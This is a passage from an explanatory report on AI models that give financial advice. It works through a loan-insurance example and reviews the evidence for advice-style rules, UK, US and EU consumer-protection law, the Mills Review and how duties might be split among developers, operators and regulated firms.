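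"This policy may not pay if your contract ends or your back stops you working, and those are the most likely reasons you'd lose income. Many policies exclude one or both. I can't tell whether yours does without the policy document. The policy would cost you £1,275 over five years. In 2025, insurers paid £39 in claims for every £100 of premiums on UK mortgage payment protection, a similar product. Here are your main options:"

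| Option | If your contract ends in eight months | If your back stops you working | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| This policy | May not pay | May not pay | £21.25 a month |
| Another insurer's policy | Check the exclusions | Check the exclusions | Ask for a quote |
| No policy, saving the same amount | You'd have £170 | You'd have what you'd saved | £21.25 a month, which you keep |

"I'd hold off until you've read the exclusions. If the policy covers both risks, it could be worth having, because £170 won't cover much. It makes sense to want protection when your work is uncertain, and I can go through the document with you."

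The answer hedges only about the exclusions, which the assistant has not seen, and states the sums plainly. If the policy turns out to cover both risks, the opening will have worried the borrower unnecessarily, but only until they read the document. Length is a bigger problem, because a borrower on the phone to a lender may not read the whole answer. In that case, it should be cut to its first sentence.

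The evidence for the six rules varies widely:

| Style constraint | Best evidence | Strength | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge only unreliable answers | Poelitz and colleagues: people accepted 36% of wrong moves instead of 78% | Moderate if the hedges are on the right answers, weak with models' own signals | Hedges on the wrong answers |
| Give numbers instead of words | Payday-loan envelopes | Analogy only | False precision |
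| Ask about circumstances first | Zheng and colleagues, and tests with simulated investors | Mixed | People check the answer less |
| Compare options before endorsing one | *Just Ask for a Table*: sponsored choices fell from 46.9% to 1.0% | Strong for sponsored flights, weak elsewhere | Good options missing from the table |
| Put the main downside first | Redesigned mortgage forms | Analogy only | The wrong downside, or needless alarm |
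| Give no all-clear without the facts | Small tests of weather and triage assistants | Weak and mixed | Withholding reassurance that is justified |

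## Duties, bans and compensation behind the advice

A style constraint protects a borrower only if the operator adopts it, and an operator that earns commission has a reason not to. The law can instead ban certain sales practices, change what advisers earn, or make firms compensate the customers they misled. These remedies also protect people who never read a warning. Several have reduced harm, though they have often also reduced the amount of credit or advice available.

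### A week between the loan and the insurance

In 2009 the Competition Commission announced a ban on selling payment protection insurance (PPI) alongside a loan. The lender had to wait seven days before offering the cover, but customers could ask for it after 24 hours. By then the customer had the loan, so a seller could no longer hint that the application depended on buying the insurance.

Barclays appealed, and in October 2009 the Competition Appeal Tribunal sent the ban back to the Commission because it had not properly weighed the inconvenience to customers who wanted to arrange both products at once. The Commission confirmed the ban a year later and brought it into force in April 2012. By then Lloyds had stopped selling PPI, in 2010, and the market had largely collapsed, so the ban's effect is impossible to isolate.

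A similar rule for car buyers gives better evidence. GAP insurance covers part of the loss when a car is written off and the motor insurer pays less than the buyer spent or still owes. Since September 2015, dealers have had to give customers information about the cover and then wait about two days before completing the sale. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimated in a 2018 evaluation that dealers' GAP sales fell by roughly a fifth. Some of the lost customers probably wanted the cover and never got round to buying it, but many seem to have decided against it after leaving the showroom.

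An AI assistant with its own checkout could bring back the practice of selling a loan and its insurance in a single conversation. A compulsory pause between the two sales would be easy to build into the software, and it wouldn't depend on how the model words its answer.

### Changing what advisers earn

At the end of 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) stopped investment advisers from taking commission on new sales. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead, and they needed higher qualifications. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform in 2014 for the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commission. Product charges had fallen, though some clients were paying more for the advice itself. Because the FSA changed pay and qualifications together, we can't credit the whole improvement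 to the commission ban.

The ban covered investments but not mortgages or protection insurance, so a seller can still earn commission on the kind of policy the contract worker in the earlier example was considering.

American rules from 2011 bar lenders from paying mortgage brokers more for a higher interest rate. They also bar brokers from collecting payment from both the borrower and the lender on the same loan. Under these rules, the broker in Woodward and Hall's example would earn the same at 8.25% as at 8.875%. Brokers may still earn a percentage of the amount borrowed, which gives them a reason to recommend a larger loan. The effect on prices is hard to measure because the rules began nationwide at the same time, after most subprime lending had ended.

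The evidence is clearer that a stricter duty changes what advisers recommend. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule requiring brokers to act in the best interest of people saving for retirement. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied its effect on variable annuities, which are investment contracts sold by insurers. Sales of the high-expense versions fell by 52%, partly because insurers made more low-expense versions available. A court struck the rule down in 2018.

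### Checking that the borrower can repay

Since 2014, American mortgage lenders have had to make a reasonable effort to check that a borrower can repay. For an adjustable loan, they can't judge this by a low introductory rate alone, so the check can protect even borrowers who don't understand the reset. If the floating rate was 10% when the family applied to borrow $200,000 at 7% for two years, the lender would have to check whether they could afford about $1,755 a month, although their first payments would be $1,331.

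DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, compared loans on either side of the rule's threshold, above which lenders faced greater legal risk. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but 15% of these loans were no longer made and another 20% of borrowers took on less debt. They estimated that the same reduction in debt would have lowered defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. This fits Foote and colleagues' evidence that falling house prices did more damage than rising payments.

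### Compulsory counselling in Chicago

From September 2006 to January 2007, Illinois required some borrowers in ten Chicago postal districts to see an independent housing counsellor before taking out a mortgage. The rule applied to people with low credit scores and, in some cases, to people who had chosen risky loans. The counsellors reported their findings to the state regulator.

Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2014) found in *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* that the pilot cut mortgage activity in these districts by about half, largely because lenders that specialised in risky loans left and fewer subprime borrowers remained. They estimated that predatory lending had raised defaults among subprime borrowers by about a third, equivalent to a rise from 15 defaults per 100 borrowers to 20.

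Counselling seems to have worked more by exposing lenders to inspection than by educating borrowers. In an earlier version of the study, the economists attributed the lower defaults mainly to lenders responding to outside review, and less to borrowers renegotiating. Some borrowers also picked safer loans to avoid the session. The pilot was short and ran just before the market collapsed, so a permanent scheme might have attracted better lenders to replace those that left.

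### Whether compensation deters

In theory, redress should make mis-selling unprofitable. Let G be what a firm gains from a bad sale, C the compensation it may have to pay, q the chance that it pays, t the delay in years and r the annual rate at which it discounts future costs. Compensation deters the firm if

q × C / (1 + r)^t > G

Alliance & Leicester earned about £640 from an average PPI policy. If it had to pay £1,600 as soon as a bad sale came to light, and this happened immediately, bad sales would lose money on average whenever the chance of paying exceeded 40%. If it paid ten years later and discounted at 8% a year, the £1,600 would be worth about £741 at the time of sale, and the chance would have to exceed 86%. Adding interest to the compensation narrows this gap, but it doesn't deter a sales manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves before complaints arrive.

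In a 2016 report, the National Audit Office found that the Financial Conduct Authority lacked good evidence that its actions were reducing mis-selling overall. Huge compensation payments for payment protection insurance show that firms had misjudged the risk, but not that they behaved differently afterwards. Complaints about one product may also fall only because sellers have moved on to another.

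### Car finance, the current test

Car lenders and dealers seem to have learned little from PPI. In 2014 the Supreme Court's *Plevin* judgment made undisclosed commission a reason for redress, and banks were by then paying out billions over PPI. Yet many car dealers still earned more for arranging loans at higher interest rates, until the FCA banned that arrangement in January 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held that the dealers did not owe borrowers a duty of loyalty. It still found one loan unfair, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55% of the total cost of the credit.

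The FCA's compensation scheme covers commission that lenders paid to dealers between 2007 and 2024. *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026) puts the bill at about £9 billion, with an average of £829 on each of 12.1 million agreements. Paying that average on every agreement would cost about £10 billion, so the total presumably allows for some customers who never claim.

Lenders and the consumer group Consumer Voice have both challenged the scheme in court. The lenders accuse the FCA of having "worked backwards" to justify it, as Norman (2026) reports in *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*. Consumer Voice, which works with claims lawyers, argues that the scheme pays drivers too little in order to spare the lenders. The FCA questions how open the group is about its commercial interests, according to International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of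 threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*.

The FCA had hoped drivers would be paid by Christmas 2026, but by June it thought payments before 2027 were unlikely. In November it said lenders could make early offers matching the scheme. Customers who accept give up any further claim (Wraight, 2026, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*), so they would presumably miss out if a court later increased the payments. Compensation for agreements made in 2007 will arrive about twenty years after the sale, so it is a weak deterrent by the formula above.

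### The people who go without

Rules that protect customers can also leave some without advice if sellers respond by leaving the market. Britain had about 40,000 financial advisers at the end of 2011 and about 31,000 a year later, when the commission ban began. Several large banks stopped advising customers with modest savings. Commission had hidden the price of advice, and many people were unwilling to pay a visible fee of several hundred pounds. The fall in adviser numbers also had other causes, including the new qualification requirements. The share of adults taking advice later recovered somewhat, from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020, according to FCA surveys.

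Only 9% of British consumers use traditional advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board. Just 30% hold life or income protection, and savers keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. If half of that money earned two percentage points more, savers would gain £3 billion a year. That figure gives an idea of what savers lose by going without advice, though most of the gain would come out of banks' profits, so the country as a whole would gain less.

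AI models could reach many of these people cheaply, but regulating them too heavily could prevent that. In an invented example, 100 people consult an assistant, and 90 end up £60 better off while ten end up £140 worse off, for a total gain of £4,000. A new duty that prevents half the bad outcomes raises the gain to £4,700. But if the duty also leads the operator to turn people away, the gain shrinks in proportion, and the duty does more harm than good once more than about 15% of users lose access. The answer would change if the losses fell on people who could not afford them.

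### What a regulated adviser must do

A British firm that recommends an investment must find out about the client's knowledge, finances and aims, including how much the client could afford to lose. It may recommend only something suitable, and if it can't get the information, it must not recommend anything. Applied to an AI adviser, this rule turns the style constraint of asking about circumstances first into a legal requirement. It would also expose the weakness that Bakshi and colleagues found, because a firm would struggle to defend a portfolio that depended so heavily on one unreliable answer.

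The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, covers more than advice. Regulated firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. That includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms also have to consider whether a product offers fair value and test whether people understand what they read. An assistant that describes loan insurance accurately but leaves most users believing the policy covers contract workers would probably fail a test of understanding.

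The duty also makes it harder for a firm to rely on a disclaimer, since the firm has to monitor what happens to customers. An individual customer can't sue over a breach of the duty alone, but can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can take action against the firm. Under a separate regime, senior managers are personally accountable for the parts of the business they run.

### Does a chatbot give regulated advice?

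Such duties generally bind only firms that the FCA has authorised. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Someone could therefore get the same recommendation from a bank's assistant and from ChatGPT, but have a right to complain to the Ombudsman only about the bank's assistant.

Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, thinks this position "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts there are "genuine legal complications". His article, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), appeared in a magazine for financial advisers, who compete with chatbots but face much stricter rules.

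A business normally needs authorisation to advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment or insurance policy. Since 2018, investment advice from most authorised firms has counted as regulated only when it is a personal recommendation, but the wider test of advice on the merits still applies to unauthorised businesses.

| What the assistant writes | How the law would probably treat it |
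|---|---|
| "Loan insurance often excludes contract workers" | General information |
| "This insurer's policy is worth buying" | Advice on a particular product |
| "With your contract, you should buy this insurer's policy" | A personal recommendation |

Chatbots can easily produce the last of these when a user describes their job and pastes in a quotation. Mills explains that the British regime regulates activities, whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries them out. Exempting a tool because its maker designed it for general use fits awkwardly with that principle.

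The best counterargument is that advising must also be a business activity for the rules to apply. A developer that charges a monthly subscription for help with essays, recipes and code may not be in the business of advising on investments, even if some users ask about them. This argument is weaker if the developer earns a fee when users buy a product it recommends. Mills warns that referral deals and paid placement could let services much like regulated ones develop outside the rules.

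Advising without authorisation is a criminal offence, so a ruling against the developers would have immediate consequences. They might apply for authorisation or make their models refuse to discuss particular products with British users. Refusal would prevent some bad advice, but people who can't afford an adviser would lose many of the benefits of using the models.

General consumer law forbids businesses to mislead customers or disguise advertising, even outside the FCA's remit. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A chatbot operator that hid a sponsorship could therefore be fined even if its answers did not count as financial advice. It would probably be harder to prove that an unsponsored answer was an unfair commercial practice.

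### What users believe about their protection

Mills reports that about 26% of British consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. That is nearly three times the 9% who use traditional advice, though people who trust a tool do not necessarily act on what it tells them.

In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers for the Mills Review, only 40% correctly identified that they would have no formal route to recourse if investment advice from a general-purpose tool went wrong, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

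The FCA found similar confusion among 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering investing, International Adviser reported in August 2026 (*Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*).

| Belief about AI and investing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI-generated financial information is regulated (wrong) | 44% |
| They would get compensation if the advice harmed them | 32% |
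| They would be happy to decide on AI output alone | 38% |
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| They need to check the sources it refers to | 86% |

Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they would learn little from the usual disclaimer. Far fewer seem to know who bears the loss. A notice that "the Financial Ombudsman cannot help you if this answer costs you money" would correct a specific false belief, and users would need to learn this fact only once.

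### The Mills Review and the FCA's reply

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published the review in July 2026. He concluded that the existing framework remains sound as long as AI compares options and people make the decisions. He expected more strain when AI prepares transactions that people merely approve, or acts continuously within limits they have set. But he thought the boundary of regulation was already under pressure, because unregulated tools influence decisions well before they carry them out.

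His first recommendation was therefore a review of that boundary within three to six months, meaning by early January 2027. It would examine how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the legal tests apply to a conversation. The FCA could then revise its guidance, ask the government to change the boundary, or leave things as they are.

The other six recommendations cover coordination between regulators, monitoring of more autonomous AI, testing of models in the FCA's AI Lab, rules for agents that act on a customer's behalf, AI tools for supervisors, and a public-interest service to help people manage money. The public-interest service could give people without an adviser an alternative to a commercial chatbot, with no commission to distort its answers.

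Mills also suggested asking the government for stronger powers. Under the Designated Activities Regime, for example, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without making the business obtain full authorisation. Lawmakers could use it to require any assistant that recommends a financial product to disclose payments from the provider, without regulating ordinary explanations of interest rates.

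In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into existing work. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline for them. She also wanted firms' incident reports to cover serious AI failures and near misses. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements, and reminded firms that they remain responsible for AI services they buy.

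The FCA does not plan to argue for new laws. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, called this "the appropriate proportionate response" in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, argues that relying on principles and outcomes has helped the regulator keep pace with AI. A detailed statute could soon be out of date. The firms and others who responded to Mills wanted to know how the existing system applied to AI, and did not ask to replace it.

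This argument is reasonable for a bank that runs its own assistant, because the Consumer Duty already covers false reassurance and the FCA can add guidance faster than Parliament can legislate. In November the FCA told firms to communicate transparently in a statement on AI agents, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*.

Existing rules offer much weaker protection to someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot. The Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules, however flexible, don't bind a developer outside the FCA's remit. Requesting disclaimers leaves that person relying on a type of remedy that has performed poorly in experiments. If the FCA is right that these tools are unregulated, their users will get the same protection only if the law changes or developers provide it voluntarily.

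Financial industry commentators welcomed Mills's proposals. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, the trade body PIMFA asks that regulated firms and AI services compete on equal terms. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural finance software, says a "plausible-sounding chatbot" won't close the advice gap and wants systems whose reasoning about suitability others can audit. Both have a commercial interest in stricter rules for chatbots, but auditable systems would be just as useful to customers.

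### American and European law

American law also depends heavily on who gives the advice. Brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and registered investment advisers owe a broader duty of loyalty and care. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed an investment newsletter to publish without registering as an adviser, because it gave every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that asks about a user's salary and debts looks much less like a newsletter, but the judgment does not settle how to treat a general-purpose model.

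European investment firms have suitability duties similar to British ones, and the EU's securities regulator said in 2024 that these firms remain responsible when they use AI. The EU's AI Act adds rules for developers and operators outside finance. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This ban might cover an extreme version of the sponsored steering in the flight and book experiments. The Act also classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains a loan is not in that class.

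The EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss. A patient injured after a defective AI product understated an emergency might therefore have a claim, but a borrower who took out a bad mortgage on the same product's advice would need another legal route.

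### Developer, operator or regulated firm

A sensible rule is to assign each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The contract worker's loan insurance shows how these duties might be divided.

| Party | What it controls | Duty that would fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and default behaviour | Test for false reassurance and false alarms, publish the results, and train the model to refuse harmful sales instructions | Cannot know every product or user |
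| Operator | System prompt, data and commission | Supply the exclusions, disclose payments, and keep them from influencing the advice | Many operators are small or based abroad |
| Regulated firm | The product and the customer relationship | Ensure suitability, monitor outcomes and pay redress | May stop serving less profitable customers |

One company can have several of these roles. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model is both the operator and the regulated firm, and OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. If the bank's assistant leaves out the contract-worker exclusion, the bank should compensate the borrower and then settle with its supplier, because the borrower can't be expected to work out whether the omission came from the training or the prompt.

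The full suitability duty is a poor fit for developers of general-purpose models, because they would have to collect financial details from anyone who asked a passing question. They can much more easily test how their models answer a few hundred standard cases, including some in which a system prompt favours a sponsor.

Operators that take commission could reasonably bear heavier duties than those that don't, because the commission gives them both a motive to mislead and the money to pay for checks. A ban on payments tied to particular products would be simpler to enforce than a rule about tone, but it might force free comparison services that depend on such payments to close. Regulators could instead require every provider to pay the same commission, which would remove the reason to favour one of them.

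A claim needs evidence, whoever bears the duty. The FSA could show what Alliance & Leicester's advisers had said because the bank recorded its calls. The equivalent for an AI adviser is a record of the conversation, the model version and the system prompt then in use. Keeping these records for years would let an ombudsman see why a borrower bought a policy, but would also store what people had disclosed about their debts and health. A narrower rule could require records only when the assistant recommends a particular product or completes a purchase, and let the customer keep a copy.
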